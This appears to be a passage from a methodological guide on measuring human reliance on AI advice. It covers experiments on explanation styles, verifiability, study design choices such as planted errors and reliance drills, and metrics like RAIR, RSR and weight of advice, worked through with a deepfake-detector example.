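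Later experiments have mostly found the same thing. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, gave 274 people AI advice with no explanation, with important features marked, with similar examples, or with both. No kind of explanation improved reliance over advice alone. Examples seemed to make the AI easier to understand but were associated with more reliance on its wrong answers, the opposite of what Buçinca and colleagues had found with meals. An assessor therefore can't pick a style of explanation from the literature and expect it to work on a new task.

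The AI systems in the early experiments were simple or simulated, but more capable systems may have the same problem. If a detector writes fluent reasons for any verdict, its users may read a plausible argument for a wrong answer, as people did in the logic questions.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. If an AI gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence stating this in a trusted encyclopedia, the person can verify the answer by reading that sentence. If the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its enthusiastic opening, the person still has to read the whole review, because the reviewer may later call the film terrible.

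Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, they did better in only three, and in those three people did just as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known, so this pattern fits the theory but isn't an independent test of it.

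The theory is also close to a truism, as they partly concede, since an explanation that lets people tell right answers from wrong ones obviously helps. It becomes testable if someone measures the effort of checking separately. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) varied that effort directly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and that over-reliance can be a choice rather than an unavoidable bias.

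Suppose an examiner needs 10 minutes to judge an image unaided, the tool is wrong on 20% of images, and missing one of its errors does as much harm as losing 20 minutes. Assume too that checking and unaided work always give the right answer. The average cost per image, in minutes, is then:

| Strategy | Explanation takes 9 minutes to check | Explanation takes 1 minute to check |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the tool's answer | 4 | 4 |
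| Check it, and redo the work if it is wrong | 11 | 3 |
| Ignore the tool | 10 | 10 |

Checking is worthwhile only when the explanation is quick to check. If an examiner lost 60 minutes to each missed error, accepting the tool's answer without checking would lose 12 minutes on average, and the examiner with the slow explanation would do best to ignore the tool.

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. In the main study, with 340 people, the drawn route reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 grids. It didn't on small or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to on the medium ones. Checking a drawn route for a crossed wall is much quicker than solving one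 of the largest mazes.

Their other studies varied the explanation and the reward. People over-relied less when the explanation was easier to follow, such as a drawn route instead of written directions like "left, up, right, up", and when a correct answer earned more money. This supports the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the reward for getting it right, but a maze suits the theory unusually well because every wrong route contained a visible mistake.

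*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested 233 people on a more realistic task, in which an AI checked complicated factual claims by splitting them into parts and finding documents for each part. Working through the parts helped people when the AI's advice was misleading, but it didn't make them more accurate overall and may have led some to reject good advice. People did worse when asked to consider how useful each document was, probably because of the extra mental effort.

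### A heat map on a suspected fake

Suppose a detector gives a portrait a 0.87 probability of being fake, and its map marks the left ear. If the examiner looks there and finds an earring that merges into the skin, the map has saved a search, and the flaw itself is evidence. This case is the most like the large maze. The map would save the most time on an image such as a crowded group photograph with one altered face.

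But if the ear looks normal, the portrait may still be fake, since the detector may have reacted to traces that nobody can see. The examiner then has to inspect the rest of the image, so the map has saved no work. The examiner can't use a map to verify a "genuine" verdict either, because that would require ruling out manipulation everywhere, including the regions the map leaves unmarked.

Fok and Weld describe two ways in which explanations mislead, and a heat map can mislead in either way. It can be plausible but wrong, as when it marks the mouth of a genuine portrait and the examiner accepts the detector's verdict that the portrait is fake. The detector can also be right for the wrong reason. If the heat map marks an empty patch of wall in a fake, the examiner may dismiss a correct verdict. Two of the image-classification studies in their table used heat maps, and in both, people and AI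 together did no better than the better of the two did alone.

Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, being able to verify the answer matters more than having a faithful explanation. If the detector reacted to compression but its map happens to lead the examiner to the merged earring, the examiner has good evidence of fakery.

The fake's original photograph would be much easier to check than a heat map, because the examiner could put it beside the fake and see what had changed. A tool that searches for originals might therefore help an examiner more than a better heat map, though only for fakes that have an original to find.

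An assessor can test whether a map helps examiners by measuring, with and without it, how long they take and how often they catch the detector's errors. The images should include some where the map marks a visible flaw, some where it marks nothing unusual, and some where the detector is wrong.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Another approach is to withhold the system's verdict. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which offers evidence for and against each likely answer and lets the person choose what to examine. A deepfake detector built this way might point to an odd shadow as evidence of fakery and to consistent camera noise as evidence against it, without showing a score such as 0.87. The person has no answer to accept and so, in theory, has to weigh the evidence.

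Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested this part of the proposal on 375 people in Germany. Participants judged how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income, given 20 facts such as age and education. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The AI was a simple statistical model, and its evidence consisted of the facts that raised or lowered its estimate. Kornowicz measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which lower is better.

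| Help given | Average Brier score | Seconds per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

Evaluative AI had the worst average score, but the differences in accuracy between the groups weren't statistically significant. People who could request evidence took longer than those without help, and 37% of them decided on at least one of the four individuals without opening both sides of the evidence.

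This was a limited test of an idea meant for important decisions by people who know the subject. The participants were lay people, and each made only four judgements, which gives a noisy measure of accuracy. The AI was also only slightly more accurate than people without help. Kornowicz also describes a 2024 experiment by Le and colleagues in which a similar design did improve decisions, without making them slower. Participants in that experiment classified house prices as low, medium or high, and saw some of the evidence without having to ask for it.

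Fok and Weld's argument may also explain the poor result. Someone's degree or part-time job makes a high income more or less likely, but it doesn't let anyone verify what that person earns. Withholding the recommendation stops people from copying it, but they still need evidence they can judge.

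## Designing a study of reliance

If an examiner answers "fake" after seeing a detector label a portrait "fake", the examiner may have followed the detector or may have spotted a flaw without its help. The answer is the same either way, so a study of reliance has to record more than the answer.

### When to show the advice

In a concurrent design, the advice appears with the case and the participant answers once. In a sequential design, the participant records a first answer, then sees the advice and gives a final answer. Suppose 100 examiners go through the sequential version with a genuine portrait that the detector wrongly calls fake:

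| First answer | Final answer "fake" | Final answer "genuine" |
|---|---|---|
| "Fake" | 22 | 3 |
| "Genuine" | 18 | 57 |

After seeing the advice, 18 examiners changed a correct answer and three changed an incorrect one. The 22 who said "fake" both times may have ignored the detector. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision already agrees with the advice.

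A concurrent study would record only that 40 examiners answered "fake". If 25 of another 100 examiners gave that answer without any advice, the researcher could attribute the difference of 15 to the detector. But the researcher couldn't see that 18 examiners had switched to "fake" and three had switched away from it.

Further stages can show people each part of the AI's advice separately. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved logic puzzles by choosing an answer, reconsidering it after seeing the AI's prediction, and reconsidering it again after seeing the explanation. Only the explanation was new at the last stage, so changes made then can be distinguished from those made after the prediction.

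However, recording a first answer may change the behaviour the study is meant to measure. Someone who has already answered "genuine" has examined the portrait and may want to defend that answer. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), an experiment with 130 people, those who had to attempt the task before using a generative AI did better and sent it more prompts than those who had it from the start. The first group's results would be a poor guide to how people perform when they don't have to try first.

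### Judging defendants before or after the advice

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the order directly. In their first experiment, 150 Spanish participants read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements pointing to guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also rated each defendant. The AI's rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

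One group judged each defendant and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. The other group confirmed or changed the AI's rating first, and then gave a judgement of their own with the rating no longer on the screen. In the third case, where the AI was wrong, the results were:

| | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI's rating first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right in their own judgement | 66.2% | 36.8% |
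| Right when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 10 people | 15 people |

People were much more accurate before they saw the wrong rating. But once the group that judged first had seen it, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, which was not significantly different from the 34.2% in the group that saw the rating from the start. The groups were small enough that judging first could still have improved the accuracy of the final decision by up to about 25 percentage points.

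Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating, so a researcher who counted acceptances would have found little automation bias. But another 67, by subtraction, settled on "medium". The wrong rating apparently left many people unsure, which would not have shown if they could choose only "guilty" or "innocent".

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of them with wrong ratings. People who judged first were again more accurate before they saw the wrong ratings. After both groups had seen them, 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of the others got all three of those cases right. In an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues cite, people who judged both before and after the advice were the most accurate, so the effect of judging first on final decisions is still uncertain.

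A study that estimates how often staff will accept a tool's errors should have participants see the tool's output and make their decisions in the same order as they do at work. Officials who use RisCanvi, a Catalan system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, see its rating first and then confirm or change it. A researcher who also wants to observe changes of mind can randomly assign some participants to record an answer before they see the output. Comparing the two groups' final answers then shows how much recording a first answer affected them.

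### Real or simulated advice

A real tool makes the errors its users will face, but the researcher can't choose when they occur. Simulating the advice allows that choice, which is how Agudo and colleagues could place their AI's only error in the third case. However, simulated errors may be easier or harder to notice than the real tool's.

Replaying a real tool's recorded output avoids much of this problem. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, first let participants query a live language model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. In their next experiment, they showed participants wrong answers that the same model had generated earlier. A laboratory could do the same with a detector by running it on the test images in advance and choosing which of its real mistakes to show.

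### How many errors to plant

Suppose a tool is wrong on 2% of cases and a researcher wants to observe 500 responses to wrong advice. At the natural error rate, this takes 25,000 judgements, or 250 from each of 100 examiners. If the tool is wrong on 20% of the test cases, 25 judgements from each examiner are enough.

Examiners who keep meeting errors in a study may stop relying on the tool, and the study will then underestimate how often they accept its errors at work. The kind of error may matter too. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes a plan to show people one, three or five errors on easy or hard tasks. It predicts that more errors will reduce use of the AI, and that errors on easy tasks will reduce it more because they are more surprising.

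Planting errors can also change the mix of cases. For example, a researcher who wants to show more cases where the AI wrongly says "fake" may have to add genuine images. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that as targets became more common, people missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms.

One solution is to show each participant a single error late in the session and recruit more participants. This gives an estimate for the group but little information about any one participant. If the study needs several errors per person, the researcher can report responses to the first error separately, since participants had not yet seen the AI make a mistake. In their second experiment, Agudo and colleagues made sure the AI was right in the first case so that participants would gain some confidence in it.

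### Control groups, payment and feedback

A group without advice shows what people would have done on their own. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people who saw a model's outputs with an unassisted group, on 46 low-confidence items that the model got right and 76 that it got wrong. The outputs raised accuracy well above the unassisted level on the items the model got right but brought no meaningful gain on those it got wrong.

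A sequential study also benefits from a group that answers twice without advice. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, among the people who judged first, the number who were accurate fell from 49 to 32 after they saw the wrong rating. Some of them might have changed their answers just because the researchers asked again.

Payment affects how much effort people put into checking advice and how willing they are to guess. Suppose a right answer earns G, a wrong one costs L, and "cannot tell" earns nothing. With a probability p of being right, answering pays only if:

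pG − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L / (G + L)

In some of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants ten cents for a correct answer and deducted ten cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile whenever a participant was more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer had cost 90 cents, the threshold would have been 90%. A study of examiners can penalize wrong identifications more heavily to reflect their greater harm, although no payment reproduces the consequences of a real case.

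Feedback lets participants learn when a tool fails. This is useful in a study of training, but forensic examiners may never find out whether they were right, so a study of their ordinary work should withhold the answers until the end.

### Experts and lay people

Raees and Papangelis searched for peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions rather than from questionnaires alone. They found 729 records and kept 22 studies, which they coded as follows:

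| Feature | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Novices | 20 |
| Users of the AI or people from the field | 2 |
| Sequential decisions | 20 |
| Concurrent decisions | 4 |
| Real AI | 15 |
| Simulated AI | 7 |

Two studies used both sequential and concurrent decisions. Most of the novices were crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. Their tasks included classifying birds, judging hotel reviews and planning trips. Half of the 22 studies described using lay people as a limitation. The count of two studies with users may be too high, because a more detailed table in the review lists only one, on medical diagnosis, and describes the other's participants as "general".

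These studies therefore provide very little evidence about experts. Using them to claim that "examiners over-rely on AI" would extend results from people doing unfamiliar tasks to people doing their own job. Examiners might catch more errors because they know what to look for, or fewer because they are busy and the tool has usually been right. The review also excluded experiments that reported only accuracy or agreement with the AI, so other studies of experts may exist.

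Agudo and colleagues used lay people partly because earlier research on risk assessment had found that lay people behaved much like professionals. A researcher in another field can check whether this holds there by giving the same cases to both groups. When experts are scarce, lay people can help test the instructions and the difficulty of the cases, leaving the experts for the main study.

### Allowing "cannot tell"

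A study that doesn't let fingerprint examiners answer "inconclusive" forces them to guess. It also can't show whether advice does harm by making people answer when they would otherwise have declined.

Marcoccia and colleagues measured this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong. Without payment for accuracy, participants declined this share of the questions:

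| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: recorded answers, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
| 3: recorded answers, without confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 4: recorded answers, shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

Across the experiments that scored correctness, unpaid participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Those with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct. In the second experiment, unpaid participants had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

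Paying participants helped only a little. In the third experiment, paid participants with AI declined 8% of the questions, while those without it declined 41%. Under the payment rule, the average participant with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and the average participant without it lost about three cents.

Asking people to rate their confidence may discourage them from declining questions. People without AI declined far fewer questions in the second experiment than in the others, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that having to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess. They didn't test this within one experiment, but a researcher could do so by asking only half the participants for ratings.

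These results come from one kind of question and an AI that was nearly always wrong. With a more accurate tool, people might be right to decline less often. The film participants also had little evidence of their own, whereas those who judged defendants had seven witness statements. This difference may explain why wrong advice made the film participants commit to an answer but left many of the others in the middle.

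### Changing only the label

A researcher can test whether people treat advice differently because it comes from an AI by keeping the advice the same and changing only its stated source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 attributed to either an AI or a colleague. The suggestion was too harsh for exercises with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for those with one, which deserved a 2.

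| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the gap 22% larger for harsh marks, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. They found no significant effect for lenient marks, but the interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When they analysed harsh and lenient marks together, though, the label's effect differed significantly between the two.

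The experiment can't show how much the suggested mark influenced the teachers, because none of them marked the exercise without one. Each teacher also judged only one exercise and could work out the fair mark by counting the right answers. The effect of the label might be larger or smaller when the fair mark is unclear.

It may also vary by profession. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label did not change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice.

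The same approach can test other parts of a display. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) had 214 university teachers judge the same student paper alongside a fictitious report from an AI-text detector, and varied only the strength of the warning and the visual risk cue. A laboratory could use this design to check whether a red banner changes examiners' decisions when the detector's score stays at 0.87.

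### Testing in live work

An organisation can slip cases with known answers into ordinary work, as researchers have done with fingerprint examiners, because people may take extra care when they know they are being tested.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding mistakes to an AI's advice to see whether its users notice. It compares these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. The organisation first decides what kind of mistake to add and assesses the risk. After the drill, it checks for harm and helps anyone who missed the mistake, starting with a simple warning.

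In one example, an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand is a drill containing a small but important medical error. The system blocks the email if the doctor tries to send it, and doctors can suspend drills when a reply is urgent. A doctor who handles 12,000 emails a year would face about 12 drills. Even if the doctor caught every error, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate would still be 22%, so the drills would be better for assessing a department than an individual doctor.

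Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A drill with planted errors therefore also needs evidence of how well people do without the AI, because someone who misses an error might have done no better alone.

Altering the advice in a real forensic case is especially problematic. The examiner might act on it, and because nobody knows the ground truth, the altered advice could turn out to be correct. An invented case avoids both problems if it looks real and the laboratory removes it before anyone outside acts on the result.

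Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills in settings such as nuclear command, where misleading a user is always too dangerous. They also warn that drills could make staff anxious, lead them to reject good advice, or push them towards unmonitored AI tools. Telling staff that drills will happen, but not when, would be less deceptive, though it might make them more careful than usual.

Hunter and colleagues present no data on whether drills work. They suggest a trial with about 150 medical students in three groups: one without AI, one with AI, and one with AI plus one or two drills followed by feedback. An optional fourth group would get the drills without feedback, which would help show whether any improvement came from the feedback or just from seeing the errors.

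### A checklist

1. Use the same order of judgement as the workplace, and add a group that records a first answer if changes of mind matter.
2. Use the tool's real output, live or recorded, or check that invented errors resemble its real ones.
3. Report how many errors participants saw, when they saw them, and how often the tool is wrong in normal use.
4. Include a group without advice.
5. Recruit people who do the job, or limit the conclusions to the kind of people who took part.
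6. Allow "cannot tell", and don't make guessing pay better.
7. Give participants only as much feedback as they would get at work.
8. Choose the main comparison before collecting data.
9. Before any covert test, decide who can stop it, how to prevent harm, and when to tell the staff.

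## Counting reliance from decisions

A sequential study records the person's first answer, the tool's advice and the person's final answer for each case. In a yes/no task, each of these is either right or wrong, so there are eight possible outcomes. Most measures of reliance are ratios between counts of these outcomes, and researchers who choose different ratios can reach opposite conclusions from the same decisions.

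### The eight outcomes

Suppose examiners judge whether 200 images are fake, see a detector's answer for each, and judge again. In the first round, the examiners and the detector are both right on 118 images, only the examiners are right on 22, only the detector is right on 42, and neither is right on 18. The examiners' first judgments are therefore right on 70% of the images, and the detector is right on 80%.

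The laboratory tries two ways of displaying the detector's answer. With display A, examiners adopt the answer on 21 of the 42 images where only the detector is right, and on 6 of the 22 where only the examiners are right. With display B, they adopt it on 36 and 17 of these images, respectively. To keep the example simple, we assume that the examiners' first answers are the same for both displays and that nobody changes an answer that matches the detector's.

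| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What the examiner does | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Keeps a right answer that the tool shares | 118 | 118 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Abandons a right answer that the tool shares | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resists wrong advice | 16 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gives up a right answer for wrong advice | 6 | 17 |
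| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepts a correction | 21 | 36 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejects a correction | 21 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Corrects an error that the tool shares | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Keeps an error that the tool shares | 18 | 18 |

The final answers are right on 155 images with display A (77.5%) and on 159 with display B (79.5%).

Casolin and colleagues compare the names researchers use for these outcomes. Accepting a correction is called "appropriate reliance" in the oldest vocabulary, "correct AI reliance" in a second and "beneficial over-reliance" in a third. A reader who sees "over-reliance" in a results table therefore has to check whether it refers to a mistake.

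### Agreement and switching

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the advice. It is 81.5% with display A and 94.5% with display B. But the examiners' first answers, given before they saw any advice, matched the detector's on 136 images, or 68%. Even two judges who never communicate will agree on 82% of cases if each is right on 90% and their errors are unrelated.

The switch fraction is the number of times the person switched to the tool's answer, divided by the number of cases where the person initially disagreed with the tool. It is 27 out of 64 (42%) for display A and 53 out of 64 (83%) for display B. Some researchers divide by all cases instead, including those where the person and the tool agreed from the start. This gives 13.5% and 26.5%, so a switch rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

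A high switch fraction shows that people changed their answers after seeing the advice, but not whether the changes were improvements. With display A, 22% of the switches were for the worse, compared with 32% with display B. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported agreement and eight reported switching.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The usual measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject. The detector is wrong on 40 images and right on 160:

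| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 24 of 40 (60%) | 35 of 40 (87.5%) |
| Right advice rejected | 21 of 160 (13%) | 6 of 160 (4%) |

Examiners are more accurate with display B than with display A, but they also over-rely on the detector much more. Both can happen because examiners and the detector disagree more often on images where the detector is right. With display B, examiners accept 15 more corrections and give up 11 more right answers for wrong advice, a net gain of four right answers.

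These two rates don't require a first answer, so a concurrent study can report them. However, they include some errors that the advice didn't cause. An examiner who ignored the detector would still "accept" its wrong answer on the 18 images where both made the same mistake, which gives an over-reliance rate of 45%. Most of display A's 60% would therefore occur even if the examiners never saw the advice.

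The same problem makes groups hard to compare. If novices are more likely than experts to make the same errors as the tool, they will have a higher over-reliance rate even if the tool's advice never changes anyone's mind.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

To separate the effect of advice from shared errors, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, count only cases where the first answer and the advice differ. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022) had already proposed treating appropriate reliance as two-dimensional. The two measures are relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

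RAIR = corrections accepted / (corrections accepted + corrections rejected)

RSR = wrong advice resisted / (wrong advice resisted + right answers given up for wrong advice)

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 21/42 = 0.50 | 36/42 = 0.86 |
| RSR | 16/22 = 0.73 | 5/22 = 0.23 |

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Someone who always adopts the advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while someone who never does has the reverse. Either measure alone can therefore make indiscriminate behaviour look good. Casolin and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues with 200 people, explanations raised RAIR but did not significantly change RSR.

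Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four outcomes in which the person's first answer and the advice agree, since an unchanged answer there isn't evidence of reliance. They treat it as collaboration rather than reliance when both are wrong and the person then finds the right answer.

This is a sensible way to isolate changes of mind, but it removes 136 of the 200 images from the example, and some of the harm may occur on those images. An examiner who was about to look again at one of the 18 shared errors might stop because the detector agreed. RAIR and RSR cannot detect this, but a comparison group that answered twice without advice might reveal it.

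A low RSR is also a problem only if people could have recognised the tool's errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to spot, from random ones, which have no recognisable pattern. If a tool made only random errors and was more accurate than its users, the users would do best to follow it every time, which would give them an RSR of 0.

Another difficulty is that participants' first answers determine which cases count towards their scores. An expert's RAIR depends only on images that the expert first got wrong, which are probably harder than the images that novices got wrong. If experts accept fewer corrections, the reason may be that they are more stubborn or that the corrections are harder to recognise as right.

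When a task has more than two possible answers, the assessor should record the actual answers as well as whether they were right. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, participants chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue. If the patient has dengue, a participant can answer "cold", see the advice "influenza" and switch to it. The participant has followed wrong advice, but in the table of eight outcomes this would count as keeping a shared error.

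### Small counts

RSR depends on only 22 of the 200 images. If the decisions are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.9 for display A's value of 0.73, and from about 0.1 to 0.45 for display B's 0.23. In this example, 22 images are enough to distinguish the two displays but not to give a precise value for either.

The sample is far too small to assess individual examiners. If ten examiners each judged 20 of the images, each would see about two where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. An examiner with two such images can only have an RSR of 0, 0.5 or 1, and one with none has no RSR at all. Averaging individual scores would also give a different result from pooling the decisions, so a study should state which method it used.

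The problem gets worse as tools improve, because a tool that is rarely wrong gives examiners few chances to resist wrong advice unless the researcher plants errors.

### More accurate without judging the advice better

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that neither accuracy nor reliance is enough by itself. People can become more accurate just by following more advice, without getting any better at telling right advice from wrong. They sort final decisions into four groups, according to whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it:

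| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 139 | 154 |
| Overrides wrong advice | 16 | 5 |
| Follows wrong advice | 24 | 35 |
| Overrides right advice | 21 | 6 |

The first two rows count the images where the final answer was right. The detector alone was right in the first and last rows, so people improve on its accuracy only if they override wrong advice on more images than they override right advice. With display A, people correct 16 of the detector's errors by overriding it but introduce 21 new ones. With display B, they correct five and introduce six. Final accuracy is therefore below the detector's 80% with both displays.

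Display B's advantage comes from how often examiners adopted the detector's answer, not from how well they chose when to adopt it. If they had adopted its answer just as often, but in randomly chosen cases among their 64 disagreements with it, they would have been right on average on about 148 images with display A and 157 with display B. They were actually right on 155 and 159, so their choices beat chance by about seven images with display A but only two with display B.

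The sensitivity index d′ gives the same result. If a hit is accepting a correction and a false alarm is giving up a right answer for wrong advice, d′ is 0.60 with display A and 0.32 with display B. Examiners were better at telling right advice from wrong with display A, but display B made them follow a fairly good detector more often, which helped more.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) scored appropriate reliance by counting both following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Adding explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 when it split its advice into parts. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and there was no sign that explanations affected responses to right and wrong advice differently. The higher score is therefore not evidence that explanations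 helped participants recognise errors.

### Technology dominance

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, start from the influence a system exerts on people's decisions, which they call technology dominance. Its harmful part is automation bias and its beneficial part is algorithm appreciation. Casolin and colleagues give the formulas for two odds ratios that compare opposite reactions to the same kind of advice. In these formulas, N is the total number of cases:

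automation bias = [G / (N − G)] × [(N − R) / R]

detrimental algorithmic aversion = [J / (N − J)] × [(N − C) / C]

G is the number of right answers people gave up for wrong advice, and R is the number of times they resisted wrong advice. J is the number of corrections they rejected, and C is the number they accepted. For display A, automation bias is (6/194) × (184/16), or 0.36.

| | Display A | Display B |
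|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 0.36 | 3.62 |
| Detrimental algorithmic aversion | 1.00 | 0.14 |

A value above 1 means the harmful reaction is more common than the beneficial one. With display A, examiners usually resist wrong advice and accept exactly half of the corrections. With display B, they give up a right answer more often than they keep it when the advice is wrong, but they rarely reject a correction.

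The odds ratios use the same four outcomes as RAIR and RSR and give the same ranking of the displays. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), which extends the framework, calls the second ratio "self-anchoring bias". Campagner and colleagues prefer odds ratios partly because the formulas include all N cases, whereas RSR uses only the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. They expect the larger number of cases to reduce the uncertainty.

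The example gives little support for this. The 95% interval for display A's automation bias is about 0.13 to 0.95. Dividing the six right answers given up by the 16 defended gives 0.38, with an interval of about 0.15 to 0.96. Including the other 178 images hardly changes the result or its uncertainty, because they contain no information about how people react to wrong advice after a right first answer.

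Under Campagner and colleagues' formula, automation bias equals 1 when RSR is 0.5 and grows without limit as RSR approaches 0, although they write that it equals 1 when RSR is 0.

### Weight of advice

If people answer with a number, they can move part of the way towards the advice. The weight of advice measures how far they go:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

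Suppose an examiner puts the probability that a portrait is fake at 40%, sees the detector's estimate of 80% and settles on 60%. The examiner has moved 20 points across a 40-point gap, so the weight of advice is 20/40, or 0.5. An examiner who keeps the original estimate has a weight of 0, and one who adopts the detector's has a weight of 1.

An examiner who moved from 40% to 20% would also get 0.5, because the formula ignores the direction of the change. Removing the absolute-value signs fixes this, and that examiner gets −0.5. The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. Moving from 78% to 84% after advice of 80% gives a weight of 3, although the estimate changed by only six points.

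The weight of advice also doesn't depend on the correct answer. If the portrait is genuine, the examiner who moved from 40% to 60% has become less accurate. To show this, an assessor can report the change in the Brier score, here a rise from 0.16 to 0.36. When answers are yes/no and the first answer differs from the advice, the weight of advice is either 0 or 1, so its average over those cases is the switch fraction.

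### Changes in confidence

Suppose an examiner in a yes/no study is 60% sure that a fake is genuine, then becomes 95% sure because the detector made the same mistake. The examiner's answer has not changed, so agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR stay the same, but the examiner may now testify with much more certainty.

Campagner and colleagues therefore include confidence in their own measure of appropriate reliance. They add up the following outcomes and divide by the number of cases:

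- corrections accepted
- wrong advice resisted
- shared errors corrected
- right answers that the tool shares, if confidence rises
- wrong answers that the tool shares, if confidence falls

In the example, the first three total 37 images with display A. If nobody's confidence changes, the score is 0.185. If confidence moves in the desired direction on all 136 images where examiner and detector agree, the score is 0.865. With display B, the two scores are 0.205 and 0.885. Most of the score can therefore come from confidence ratings rather than decisions.

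Their second measure, appropriate influence, compares this score with the score expected by chance:

appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − appropriate reliance) / (1 − appropriate reliance expected by chance)

The chance-corrected reliance score is 1 if reliance is perfect, 0 if it is no better than chance, and negative if it is worse than chance. The chance level assumes that people decide independently of the AI and that their confidence is equally likely to rise or fall.

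The influence index, their third measure, is the increase in chance-corrected agreement with the AI after people see its advice. If half of all answers in the example are "fake" at every stage, chance agreement is 50%, and chance-corrected agreement rises from 0.36 to 0.63 with display A and to 0.89 with display B. The influence index is therefore 0.27 for A and 0.53 for B. Unlike appropriate influence, the index counts a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one.

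### Four medical studies

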